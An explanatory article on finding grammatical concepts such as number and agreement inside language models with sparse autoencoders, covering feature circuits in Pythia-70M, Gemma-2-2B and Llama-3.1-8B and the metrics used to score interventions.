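# Grammatical concepts as interpretable features in large language models

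## Grammatical concepts, features and the tools for finding them

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Good prediction requires correct grammar. After "the keys", the verb "are" is much more likely than "is", and after the French article "la", a feminine noun is much more likely than a masculine one. To predict well, a model must therefore represent something like number and gender in the values it computes between input and output. Interpretability research studies these internal values and asks, among other questions, whether grammatical categories appear in them as separate units that a person can locate, name and alter, or whether the information is spread out in a form that doesn't match any category linguists use.

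Since 2024, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for grammatical concepts inside language models. SAEs are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned list. Most of the evidence comes from openly available models with 70 million to about 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the findings may not hold for larger models.

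### Number, gender, tense and agreement

Number is the distinction between singular and plural. English marks it on nouns (key, keys), on a few determiners (this, these) and, in the present tense, on verbs (is, are; opens, open). The ending -s makes a noun plural but a verb singular, which matters when testing whether a unit inside a model responds to number or only to spelling. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must match, as in French "la table" (feminine) and "le livre" (masculine). These classes need not reflect sex. English has little grammatical gender beyond its pronouns. Tense places an event in time, as in "walks" and "walked". Subject and object are roles in a clause, not properties of a word. In "the dog chased the cat", the dog is the subject and the cat is the object. If the two nouns are exchanged, their roles switch, though the sentence contains the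 same words.

Subject–verb agreement is the rule that a verb's form matches the number of its subject. A standard example, which the survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also uses, is "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". The plural "keys" determines the verb's form, but the singular "cabinet" stands right before the verb. A noun in that position is called a distractor because it could lead a model to choose the wrong verb form. (Much of the literature says "attractor" instead, and Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, reserve "distractor" for adverbs between subject and verb.) Such sentences help distinguish a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun, which would produce "is", from one that follows the structure of the sentence, which would produce "are". According to Giulianelli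 and colleagues, in *Under the Hood* (2018), a model has to detect the number of the subject, keep that information across the words in between, and work out which noun goes with which verb.

Experiments on agreement rely on minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the grammatical concept under study. "The key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet" form a minimal pair for number. Any difference in the model's internal values between the two must come from changing "key" to "keys".

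### How a transformer carries number to the verb

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the running vector at each token, called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention compares the vector at the current token with those at earlier tokens, gives each earlier token a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current vector. The MLP (or feed-forward) part then transforms each token's vector separately. The values at a given layer and token are the model's activations there. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last token alone. In "the keys to the cabinet", the last token is "cabinet", so one or more attention steps must carry the information that "keys" is plural to that position before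 the model can give "are" a higher probability than "is".

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A search for number can start with single neurons, each of which is one coordinate of these activations, usually inside an MLP layer. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) reports that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic. It attributes this to superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap.

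Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each represents one feature. If only one feature is on, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −½. A threshold at zero removes the negative readings, so the plane stores three features without error. If all three are on at equal strength, they cancel to zero, which is indistinguishable from all three being off. The arrangement therefore works when features are rarely on together, which is plausible for language because a sentence touches on very few of all possible topics. However, the coordinates of the plane no longer correspond to individual features.

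Every neuron could also look mixed without overlap or interference, if the directions are perpendicular to one another but rotated away from the neuron axes. Noise in training may leave redundant, mixed neurons too. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. Whether the cause is superposition or rotation, the practical advice for finding number or tense is to search among directions in the activation space instead of among neurons.

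### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns such directions from a large sample of activations, without labels. It writes the activation vector x at one layer and token as

x = b + Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x)

where each vᵢ is a learned direction, fᵢ(x) is the strength with which that direction is present, b is a constant vector, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the sum misses. A feature is a direction vᵢ together with its activation fᵢ(x) on each token. To compute the activations, the SAE typically multiplies x by a learned matrix, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained SAEs of this form on a model of 70 million parameters and gave them 64 times as many directions as x has coordinates. On any one token nearly all the activations are zero. For the token "keys" one might hope to find a feature for plural nouns,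 another for locks and doors, and not many more.

Training has to balance two aims. In the simplest version the SAE minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the reconstruction, that is, x without the error. Using more features lowers the first term and raises the second, and λ sets the rate of exchange. A large λ yields short sums that a person can read but that leave out more of x. (The directions all have length 1; otherwise the SAE could halve an activation, double the direction, and cut the penalty for free.) In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x, and nothing prevents grammatical information from sitting in that remainder. A small error is no guarantee either. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, stress that the objective rewards reconstruction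 and sparsity, while recovery of a particular structure, such as a grammatical distinction, is a separate matter that needs its own test.

Later variants mostly change how the SAE achieves sparsity. The L1 version uses the penalty above, which also shrinks activations that should stay as they are. For a single feature of true strength 2, for example, (2 − f)² + λf is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2. The TopK version, which Gao and colleagues use in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each input. The Gated version computes whether a feature is on separately from how strong it is, and penalises only the first step. The Matryoshka version, from Bussmann and colleagues in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trains a nested series of dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct x by itself,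 so the smallest must cover broad properties. Better reconstruction does not always make features clearer. Shi and colleagues report that human raters in a blinded comparison found Gated features about as interpretable as those of the older design.

Because features come from training and not from linguists' categories, researchers have to establish case by case whether a feature matches a grammatical concept. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. To propose a label for a feature, a researcher or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active.

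### Three kinds of evidence

The first check on a feature labelled "plural" is whether it fires on plural words and stays at zero elsewhere. A handful of top examples proves little. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random directions looked coherent about as often as those for trained neurons. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask that a label predict the feature's activity on unseen positive and negative examples, including hard negatives that rule out similar explanations. The test words for a plural feature would include "children" and "geese", which are plural without -s, and "opens" and "bus", which end in -s but are not plural nouns. The feature should also fire on a range of plural nouns, which would distinguish it from a feature for the word "keys".

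A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, trained to read a labelled concept from a model's activations. If a probe can tell singular from plural subjects at the token "cabinet", information about number has reached that token, but the model may not use it. Shi and colleagues point out that even randomly initialised networks make many properties of the input linearly readable. A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding an answer already present in the activations. Poor results are hard to interpret too, because a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one would recover.

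When the concept is known in advance, an SAE should be compared with a probe on the raw activations. Peng and colleagues describe a test on 113 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built on the model's own activations. They argue that SAEs are useful when nobody can specify the concept beforehand. This weakens the case for using them to study grammar, where the concepts have had names for centuries. However, a probe for a named category will not reveal which finer distinctions a model draws within "plural" or "past".

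Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention, because observing when the feature fires or training a probe leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Ablation sets a feature or neuron to zero or to its average value. Activation patching replaces its value on one input with its value on another, usually the other half of a minimal pair. Steering sets it to a chosen value to change what the model writes. With an SAE, the edit should change only the feature and keep the error term ε(x), which gives x + (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)vᵢ, where f′ᵢ is the new activation. Replacing x with the reconstruction would also discard ε(x), and the result would mix the effect of the feature with damage from the missing term.

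Interventions can mislead researchers about how a model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which patching changed a model's answer through a route that had been inactive before the intervention, so the edit did not identify the normal mechanism. Conversely, removing a feature that a model does use may have little effect, because other components carry the same information. The effect of removal depends on the model's size. Shi and colleagues report that ablating one neuron for French text raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

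### The indirect effect on "The teacher" and "The teachers"

The indirect effect puts a number on an intervention: it is the change in a chosen output measure when a researcher alters one internal component and leaves the input as it was. Marks and colleagues explain it with the minimal pair "The teacher" and "The teachers" and the measure

m(x) = log P(are | x) − log P(is | x)

which is positive when the model favours "are". For a component a, the indirect effect is m on "The teacher", with a set to the value it takes on "The teachers", minus m on "The teacher" left alone.

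The following example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic, and all logarithms are natural. A feature has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers".

| Run (invented numbers) | P(is) | P(are) | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The teacher", unaltered | 0.20 | 0.01 | −3.00 |
| "The teachers", unaltered | 0.01 | 0.20 | +3.00 |
| "The teacher", feature patched to 4 | 0.12 | 0.03 | −1.39 |
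| "The teachers", feature ablated to 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | +2.20 |

The patch has an indirect effect of −1.39 − (−3.00) = 1.61. Changing the input itself moves m by 6.00, so this one feature produces about 27% of the full shift. The odds still favor "is" by four to one, which is normal when patching a single component. Ablating the same feature on the plural input gives 2.20 − 3.00 = −0.80, about half the size of the patching effect. Such a gap can arise when other components also encode the plural and compensate for the loss. The effect also depends on the replacement value. A neuron may seldom be at zero on real text, which is one reason to patch in a value from a natural input.

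Not all studies use this scale. Finlayson and colleagues report the relative change in the ratio of the two probabilities. In the invented example, the patch moves P(are)/P(is) from 0.05 to 0.25, which they would report as an effect of 4, and swapping the whole subject moves it from 0.05 to 20, an effect of 399. Figures on the two scales are not comparable. Running the model separately for each of many thousands of features is impractical, so large studies estimate the effects from gradients. They then judge whole sets of features by faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a set preserves on its own.

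### Agreement research before sparse autoencoders

Agreement was a test case for neural networks well before SAEs. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested this on LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sentence one token at a time. Networks trained directly on agreement handled distractors reasonably well, but one trained only to predict words did worse than chance in the hardest cases, and the paper concluded that training on prediction alone was not enough to learn agreement. Transformers trained on prediction later did much better. Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to track grammatical number through a recurrent network.

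Finlayson and colleagues then measured the indirect effects of single neurons in GPT-2 and two other transformers. In GPT-2 they found one mechanism that was active only when the subject and verb were adjacent, and another for when they were separated. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) found the same split in multilingual models across English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. In English, the neurons with the largest effects overlapped between sentence structures but hardly at all with the neurons behind common word pairs, which suggests that they are involved in agreement rather than just common word pairings. Ranking neurons by effect identifies which ones matter for the verb, but not what each one means. Because single neurons rarely have a clear meaning, Marks and colleagues repeated the analysis with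 SAE features.

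## A circuit of features for subject–verb agreement in a small model

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues looked for the features Pythia-70M uses to choose between singular and plural verbs, and how those features connect. Pythia-70M is an open model with six layers and 70 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They wanted to find a circuit, which is a small set of connected components that accounts for a behaviour. Earlier circuits mostly consisted of neurons or attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer), which were hard to label because they had mixed roles.

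### Features as parts of the model

The study used 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M. One is for the embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, and each layer has three more, for its attention output, its MLP output and the residual stream. The SAEs were trained on about 2 billion tokens from The Pile, a large public text collection. The average number of features active on a token ranges from 3 in the embedding SAE to 215 in one of the attention SAEs. In a sample of 512 tokens, the share of features active at least once ranged from 12% to 45% across the SAEs.

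The SAE computes these features, not the model. To treat them as parts of the model, Marks and colleagues ran the model with each activation vector x replaced by the SAE's sum for it, including the error ε(x). The model's output stays the same, but the computation now passes through the separate values fᵢ, so a researcher can alter one of them or calculate how sensitive the output is to it. Each feature activation and each error vector at each token position becomes a node in a graph, so a plural-noun feature at "girls" and the same feature at the following "that" are two nodes.

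### Four sentence structures

The sentences, adapted from Finlayson and colleagues' agreement data, cover four structures. Two contain a relative clause (a clause that modifies a noun, such as "that the managers like").

| Structure | Example input | Verb choice | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are | parents |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like | managers |
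| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do | athlete |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have | secretaries |

Each item is a minimal pair of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. The distractor keeps its number, so it conflicts with the subject in exactly one sentence of each pair. For example, "cars" conflicts with "the secretary" but matches "the secretaries". The output measure m is the log probability of the correct verb form for the altered sentence minus the log probability of the correct form for the original. A node with a positive indirect effect therefore helps the model choose the correct verb.

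### Estimating the effects from gradients

Attribution patching is the simplest way to estimate indirect effects from gradients. Call the original sentence "clean" and the altered one "patch". The estimate for a node a is

ÎE = ∇ₐm (at a = a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

The gradient ∇ₐm gives the rate at which m changes when a changes slightly, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from the clean value to the patch value. One forward pass on each sentence gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all nodes.

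The assumption fails when a feature's effect is not proportional to its strength, for example because a later MLP layer responds only above some threshold. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a feature's activation a is 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", and that m = −3 + 0.1a + 0.075a². Patching the activation from 0 to 4 raises m from −3.0 to −1.4, an effect of 1.6. The slope at a = 0 is only 0.1, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, a quarter of the true value.

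Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the two values:

ÎE = (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm (at a = α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Marks and colleagues used N = 10, with α = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9. In the invented example, the ten points are 4.0, 3.6, ..., 0.4, the average slope is 0.43, and the estimate is 1.72, much nearer to 1.6. This takes extra computation, which grows with N and with the depth of the model, because two nodes cannot share a calculation if one is downstream of the other.

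On 30 inputs, attribution patching generally matched the exact effects for Pythia-70M but underestimated them in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients gave better estimates there, and the main experiments use that method. Later work on number features, which the next section covers, raises doubts about using gradients to choose features at all.

### Thresholds and edges

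The next step is to average each node's estimated effect over the sentence pairs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. The circuit can therefore include nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit, and no single threshold is correct.

Edges are selected using a similar estimate. For an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d, the estimate is how much m would change if u took its patch value and affected m only through its direct influence on d, with every node between them held at its clean value. It is calculated by multiplying the sensitivity of m to d, the direct sensitivity of d to u, and the difference between u's patch and clean values. Edges with estimates below a second threshold are removed.

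### Faithfulness and completeness

A list of nodes with large individual effects might still fail to do the job together. To test this, Marks and colleagues ablated every node outside the circuit C, setting it to its average value over the data at that token position, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The faithfulness of the circuit is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the average of the output measure with only C intact, m(M) is its average for the full model, and m(∅) its average with every node ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model that has lost all information about the particular sentence. Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. If C contains all that matters, the rest of the model should score 0.

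The test uses sentence pairs that were not used to find the circuit and that contain different words. Early layers mostly deal with specific words, so a node found with one set of nouns may not help with another. The score therefore ignores the first third of the circuit. Marks and colleagues specify in the preprint that scoring starts at layer 2, counting from 0. Faithfulness thus measures how well the circuit handles grammatical number after the first layers have processed the words. It doesn't measure how the model recognises a plural noun in the first place. It also covers only the nodes, so a wrong edge would not lower it.

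Marks and colleagues report in the published paper that about 100 nodes account for most of Pythia-70M's performance; they gave the number as fewer than 100 in the preprint. When they applied the same method to neurons, they needed about 1,500 to account for half the performance. "Neuron" here means any single coordinate of the same activation vectors, including those of the residual stream. In the completeness tests, ablating a few nodes from the feature circuit removed the model's ability to choose the verb, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later disputed this contrast, reporting neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits.

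### What error nodes contribute

The comparison favors the features in one respect, because an error node counts as a single node even though it is a whole vector, with as many coordinates as the activation it belongs to. A neuron is only one coordinate. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not comparable and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP layers reduced the circuits' performance somewhat. Removing the residual stream errors as well severely disrupted the model, and even large circuits could not reach the earlier level of performance.

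The quality of the SAEs may explain this. Replacing an attention output with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by at most 0.05, but doing the same to the residual stream raised it by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. The residual stream carries everything that later layers will use, so whatever its SAE misses is lost to all of them. Some of the missing information evidently concerns number, but its form is unknown because an error vector has no top examples from which to derive a label. While developing the method, Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better. They suggest that this share could be used to measure SAE quality.

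### Tracing agreement across a relative clause

Marks and colleagues labelled by hand a circuit for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have". Its 86 nodes (69 features and 17 error nodes) fall into groups by token position.

At the subject noun, the circuit has 48 features and 8 error nodes that detect number, from the embeddings up to layer 4. The node-by-node diagram that Marks and colleagues showed in a 2025 talk has features for single words near the bottom, such as "boy", "woman" and "mother" in the embeddings and "boys" and "women" in the MLP layers. Above them are broader features, labelled "plural professions", "animate plural nouns" and "plural nouns", for example. A feature labelled "plural subjects" appears only late. The circuit includes features for single words because effects are averaged over sentences with different subjects. Switching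 "boys" to "boy" changes the feature for "boy", and if "boy" is the subject often enough, that feature's average effect passes the threshold.

The circuit has 5 features and 4 errors in layers 2 and 3 at the word "that", which marks the start of the relative clause. Labels in the diagram include "relative pronouns", "prepositions and relative pronouns" and "tokens after plural nouns". The circuit has another 16 features and 5 errors in layers 4 and 5 at the last token of the clause ("sees"), from which the model predicts the verb. Some of these features detect the end of a plural noun phrase. Most promote a singular, plural or unmarked verb form. The unmarked form is the bare form, such as "like", which English also uses for the plural.

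Two pathways connect these groups. In one, the detectors at "girls" feed features that generically promote matching verb forms. The other begins with the same detectors but uses the features for clause boundaries to carry the number of "girls" to the end of the relative clause, where it can affect the choice between "has" and "have". Attention in the upper layers then moves this information to the last token. This is close to a linguist's account, in which a speaker identifies the subject, recognises that a clause interrupts the sentence, and returns to the subject when the clause ends.

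The label "relative pronouns" is incomplete, because the features it covers must also vary with the number of the preceding noun. Both gradient estimates contain the factor a_patch − a_clean, so a feature that responded to "that" equally after "girl" and after "girls" would have an estimated effect of zero and could not enter the circuit. For the same reason, the method cannot detect any component whose activation is the same in both sentences of a pair. The distractor is the same word in both sentences, so the lack of nodes there in the diagram does not show that the model makes no use of it.

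### Why 86 nodes reach only 0.21

The labelled circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. It covers one structure at one threshold, which Marks and colleagues chose to keep the number of labels manageable, requiring only that faithfulness exceed 0.2. The claim that about 100 nodes explain most of the performance is based on a curve that averages all four structures over a range of thresholds. The two results are compatible because an average can exceed 0.5 while an individual structure remains far below it.

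Agreement across a relative clause may well need more nodes than the average structure. A feature counts as a separate node at each position where it matters, and "The girls that the teacher sees" has six words, compared with two in "The parents". Of the 86 nodes, 56 are at the subject noun, and many of these are in the embeddings and first layers, which the faithfulness score leaves out. Those early nodes make the diagram larger but cannot raise the score.

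A faithfulness of 0.21 is easier to understand as odds. Suppose a full model favours the correct verb by 3.0 in log probability, as in the invented example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", and has no preference when every node is ablated. Its odds are 20 to 1. A circuit with faithfulness 0.21 would favour the correct verb by 0.63, or odds of about 1.9 to 1. The labelled features give a readable account of part of the mechanism, but most of the model's confidence comes from unlabelled nodes. This is compatible with the completeness result, because a few features can be necessary for a behaviour and still be far from sufficient to produce it.

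### Overlap between the structures

In Pythia-70M, the circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase shares more than 85% of its features with the circuit for agreement across a relative clause. Many features respond to both the preposition in "the secretaries near the cars" and the relative pronoun in "the athlete that the managers like". Syntacticians analyse these as different constructions, but the model processes them mostly the same way, as material that separates a noun from its verb.

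The circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a relative clause have no boundary detectors. In "The athlete that the managers like", the subject "managers" stands directly before "like", and number detectors in the early layers feed verb-form promoters in the later ones, as they do in "The parents are". Many of the number detectors and promoters appear in all the circuits. Finlayson and colleagues found a matching division among neurons in GPT-2, according to whether anything separates the subject from the verb. How much the circuits overlap is less certain, because the labelled circuits for these two structures use a node threshold of 0.2 and the others use 0.1, and the stricter threshold removes features that might have been shared.

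### The crowdworkers' ratings

Marks and colleagues also asked people to rate how interpretable the units are. Each rater saw the tokens on which a unit was most active, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the unit was ablated, and example texts with the activations shaded. The rater then described the unit and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100. The sample included random units, the 30 units with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause, and the 30 with the largest effects on a classifier that tells professors from nurses in short biographies.

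| Units | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on the biography classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features scored well above neurons in every row, and features that matter for agreement scored above random ones. The agreement features still scored 19 points below those from the biography task, which respond to nursing terms or women's names, for example. The raters may account for part of that gap. They were machine learning researchers, not linguists, recruited from the Slack channel of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety. Marks and colleagues observed that the raters often described a feature by subject matter ("text about politics") and overlooked its syntactic context ("plural nouns"). A plural-noun feature whose top examples share no topic would look incoherent to such a rater. Marks and colleagues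 labelled the features in the agreement circuits themselves, knowing that the task was agreement.

The researchers also tested their feature labels for the biography classifier, which they did not do for the agreement circuit. The classifier's training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers examined the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and ablated them. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. Human labels can therefore be good enough to predict an edit's effect, though the features in this case mostly concerned names, pronouns and topics.

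### Infinitives without sentence pairs

Minimal pairs require a researcher to know in advance which grammatical concept to vary. In a further experiment, Marks and colleagues instead collected passages from The Pile in which Pythia-70M confidently predicted the right next token, grouped them automatically by the model's internal state, and computed a circuit for each group. Since there is no second sentence to patch from, a node's indirect effect here is the effect of setting it to zero.

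One group consists of places where "to" introduces an infinitive, and its circuit contains two mechanisms. One feature responds to words that an infinitive can directly follow, and it promotes "to" in "They were excited to". Another responds to the object of a verb or preposition and promotes "to" in "They asked us to". Both paths reach the output in the last layer without fully merging. English grammars draw a similar distinction between infinitives that follow their governing word and those that follow an object, although the method was not set up to look for it. The evidence is weaker than for agreement, because the researchers interpreted this circuit by reading its features and consider how to evaluate such automatically found groups an open problem.

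### The same analysis on Gemma-2-2B

The published version repeats the agreement experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers, using Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs with 16,384 features each. About 500 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 50,000 neurons to explain half of it. Some features with large effects were active almost only on the special token that opens every text. These features were hard to interpret, and Marks and colleagues did not label them.

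Gemma's labelled circuit for relative clauses has 223 nodes and again a faithfulness of 0.21. It contains the same kinds of detectors and promoters and the same two pathways as the circuit in Pythia-70M, and it shares over 85% of its features with Gemma's circuit for prepositional phrases. The larger model also has features that Marks and colleagues call noun phrase number trackers. These register the number of a phrase's head noun and stay active until the phrase ends. One tracker, in the layer 12 residual stream, is active throughout plural noun phrases except on singular distractor phrases inside them. Trackers promote the matching verb form at every position, most strongly at the end of the phrase, where a verb is likely to come next. Gemma can thus keep the subject's number available across the intervening words and also retrieve it from the noun when the clause ends.

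## How three models mark plural and singular

The circuits that Marks and colleagues traced contain detectors for number and features that promote singular or plural verbs, but they don't show whether a model represents singular and plural in the same way. A model could have one set of features for singular nouns and another for plural nouns. Or it could mark only the plural and treat any noun without the mark as singular, much as English spelling adds -s to "key" to make it plural. Linguists call this second kind of contrast privative. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) argue in a preprint, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, that number is privative in Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They traced whole circuits only in Pythia-70M and looked only at the embeddings in the two larger models.

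### Sentences, autoencoders and feature names

Three of the sentence sets come from Marks and colleagues: agreement across a prepositional phrase, across a relative clause, and within a relative clause. Solinsky and Pakhomov added 200 pairs with longer relative clauses, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for". They wrote these with ChatGPT and edited them by hand so that every sentence has 11 tokens.

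For Pythia-70M, new TopK and Matryoshka SAEs were trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They decompose the output of each attention and MLP layer before it joins the residual stream, because the stream already mixes the contributions of all earlier layers. Two more SAEs cover the embedding matrix and the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each feature's name gives its location and number. For example, 0:mlp:134 is feature 134 in the MLP output of layer 0, and 5:attn:966 is feature 966 in the attention output of layer 5. The prefixes "we" and "wu" stand for the embedding and unembedding matrices.

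With one exception, the SAEs explained 80–90% of the variance in the activations. SAEs for an untrained copy of Pythia-70M, whose weights are random, explained about as much. Evidence for the features therefore has to come from interventions.

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on the embedding matrices of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features respectively. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so the results for these models show how grammatical number is stored with each noun in the vocabulary and how strongly it affects a later verb, but not how that information reaches the verb.

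### Why one verb pair is not enough

Marks and colleagues measured each input with a single verb pair, such as "is" and "are". But "is" also forms the progressive ("is running") and "has" forms the perfect ("has left"), so a feature that affects the choice between "has" and "have" may have more to do with tense or aspect than with number. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore wanted a score that covers hundreds of ordinary verbs.

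The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, makes it awkward to mark verbs as singular or plural. Pythia has a token for the ending "s" but rarely produces it after a common verb. "Go" and "goes", for example, are unrelated entries in the vocabulary, so the model has to learn for each verb which form is singular. The tokeniser can also split rarer verbs in odd places. For example, "uphold" is one token, but "upholds" is "up" followed by "holds".

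Solinsky and Pakhomov kept only verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens, in lower case and with a leading space. They also dropped words that are often nouns, such as "houses", by running a parser over 100,000 sentences and keeping those that served as verbs more than 75% of the time. This left 367 pairs. The score for a prompt is

B = n · Σ w(v) · p(v) · ln [P(v singular) / P(v plural)]

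where the sum runs over the 367 verbs and a higher value means a stronger preference for singular forms. The logarithm stops three very frequent pairs (is/are, has/have, does/do) from swamping the rest.

The factor w(v) gives less weight to verbs that are unlikely in the context. It equals −1 / ln(P), where P is the combined probability of the two verb forms before any intervention. A pair with P = 0.1 has a weight of 0.43 and a pair with P = 0.0001 has a weight of 0.11, so a pair that is a thousand times more likely counts four times as much. Some weighting of this kind is necessary because Pythia-70M makes mistakes on rare continuations. After "The dogs that the cat sees", it gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" only 0.00005.

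The factors p(v) and n penalize side effects, so an intervention scores well only if it changes the form of the verb and little else. The factor p(v) shrinks a verb's contribution if the intervention makes both forms of that verb more likely or both less likely, and n shrinks the whole score if the intervention shifts probability between verbs and other words. Solinsky and Pakhomov chose these factors by trial, after looking at how patches changed Pythia-70M's output, so the exact values of B have no meaning outside this study. The scores for singular and plural typically differ by 2 to 3 for an easy pair of sentences, but the difference falls towards zero when a distractor interferes.

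### From Cliff's delta to the strength ratio

Patching every feature in every sentence would take too long, so the procedure begins with faster filters. One is Cliff's delta, which measures how far two groups of numbers overlap. Across all possible pairings of a plural sentence with a singular one, it is the share in which the feature is stronger in the plural sentence, minus the share in which it is weaker. As an invented example, a feature might have activations of 0, 0 and 1 on three singular nouns, and 0.5, 3 and 4 on three plural nouns. The plural value is higher in eight of the nine pairings and lower in one, so the delta is 7/9, or 0.78. Only the order matters, so an activation of 400 in place of 4 would give the same delta. Solinsky and Pakhomov dropped features with a delta between −0.7 and 0.7.

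A second filter multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of B and keeps the 100 highest and 100 lowest products at each token position. The features that remain go on to activation patching, in both directions between the sentences of each minimal pair. Solinsky and Pakhomov express the result as a ratio that they call strength:

singularising strength = (B of the plural sentence after the swap − B of the plural sentence) / (B of the singular sentence − B of the plural sentence)

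Suppose B is 1.5 for "The dog in the park" and −1.5 for "The dogs in the park", and a feature has activation 0 at "dog" and 5 at "dogs" (these numbers are again invented). If setting the feature to 0 at "dogs" raises B from −1.5 to 0, its singularising strength is 1.5 / 3, or 0.5, because B has moved halfway to its value for the singular sentence. The pluralising strength uses the same formula with the two sentences exchanged. If setting the feature to 5 at "dog" lowers B from 1.5 to 1.2, the pluralising strength is −0.3 / −3, or 0.1. The 27% in the earlier example of "The teacher" was a pluralising strength calculated from one verb pair.

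Solinsky and Pakhomov averaged these ratios over all sentence pairs and treated a feature as important if either strength exceeded 0.2. They measured links between features with the same ratio, replacing B with the activation of a later feature. They removed a link from the diagram as indirect if it fell below the threshold once everything between the two features was held at its normal value.

### Features for the plural and a default for the singular

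Almost every embedding feature that passed these tests is high on plural nouns and low on singular ones. The strongest in each model are as follows.

| Model and feature | Structure | Singularising strength | Pluralising strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, we:533 | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | Across a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | Within a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
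| Llama-3.1-8B, we:440 | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | Across a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | Within a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M, we:97 | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | Across a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | Within a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |

Gemma's 1.10 means that swapping this feature alone moved the verb preference slightly further than replacing the plural noun with the singular one. The other differences between the two nouns must, on balance, push the preference slightly the other way.

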